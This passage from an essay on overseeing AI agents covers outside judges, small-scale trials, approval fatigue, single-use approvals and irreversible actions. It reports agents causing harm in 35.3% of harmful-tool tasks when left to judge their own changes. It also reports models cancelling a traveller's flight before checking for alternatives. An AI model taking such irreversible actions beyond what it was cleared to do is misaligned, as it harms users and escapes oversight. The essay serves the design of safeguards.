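Experiments by Wu and colleagues support having someone other than the agent judge the result. They compared CAPER with a system called YoloFS, which shows the agent what each command has changed and leaves it to undo any damage. Of the 102 tasks with a harmful tool, 35.3% ended in harm with YoloFS and 7.8% with CAPER. CAPER also judges each command before making its changes permanent, so the outside judge may not explain the whole difference.

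The company can sensibly let the agent suggest extra trials, but not remove any, choose the accounts or set the abort criteria. The company can also test the trial itself. If staff plant ten known mistakes in a copy of the plan and the trial finds eight, it seems to catch about 80% of such mistakes. With only ten planted, the true figure could be from about 44% to 97%, and it could be even lower for mistakes nobody thought to plant.

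### Do people approve trials too easily?

People may think less carefully about an action when it is called a trial. The evidence is indirect. Wu and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users approved 93% of the permission requests from its programming agent, Claude Code. Many of those requests were probably harmless, and the figure does not compare trials with other actions. Still, someone who approves nearly every request may stop reading them carefully.

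Asking users for approval less often could help. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), some products automatically approve whatever an agent does inside a sandbox and interrupt the user only when it tries to act outside. This saves people's attention for the decisions that matter, provided the sandbox works.

The request should also describe the real effects. "Charge 1,000 customers about $14,500 in total" makes the manager think about the customers, while "run the billing pilot" sounds harmless. Approval of the trial must not carry over to the full change. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes software that ties each approval to a single use. If the target, the amount or the state of the system changes, the approval no longer counts. Under such a rule, an agent with permission to charge 1,000 customers would have to ask again before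 charging the other 199,000.

### When no safe trial exists

Some actions can't be usefully tried on a small scale. An agent might propose publishing a confidential document, or deleting the only copy of a company's old records. Deleting a tenth of the records would show that the delete command works, but not whether anyone will need them in five years.

Analysis can sometimes replace a trial, as it had to before the Trinity test. Staff could list the laws, contracts and lawsuits that might require the old records. Independent reviewers should then examine this evidence before reading the agent's argument for the plan. A second copy of the same AI model is a weak substitute for these reviewers because it is likely to repeat the agent's mistakes.

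Delaying an irreversible action leaves time to reconsider it. The company could move the records to cheap storage, block access to them for a year and delete them only if nobody has asked for them. It would pay a little for storage and would learn of any need for the records that arose within the year.

If an action could cause a very large loss and nobody can show that the loss is unlikely, the remaining choice is to refuse the action. Companies should not rely on the agent to refuse. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks that differed in one detail, so that the agent should act in one and decline or ask a question in the other. The best model handled both correctly in only 59.5% of pairs. Some models cancelled a flight before checking whether the traveller could get another one, and then reported the problem. Newer models may do better,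 but a company can prevent the worst mistakes more reliably by not giving the agent permission to take the actions that could cause them.

Refusing a proposed action can also do harm. If an agent detects an attack on a hospital's network and proposes erasing the infected computers, there may be no time for a trial or a long review. Someone then has to decide using the evidence available, and should usually prefer a step that leaves other choices open, such as disconnecting, rather than erasing, the computers that patients do not immediately depend on.
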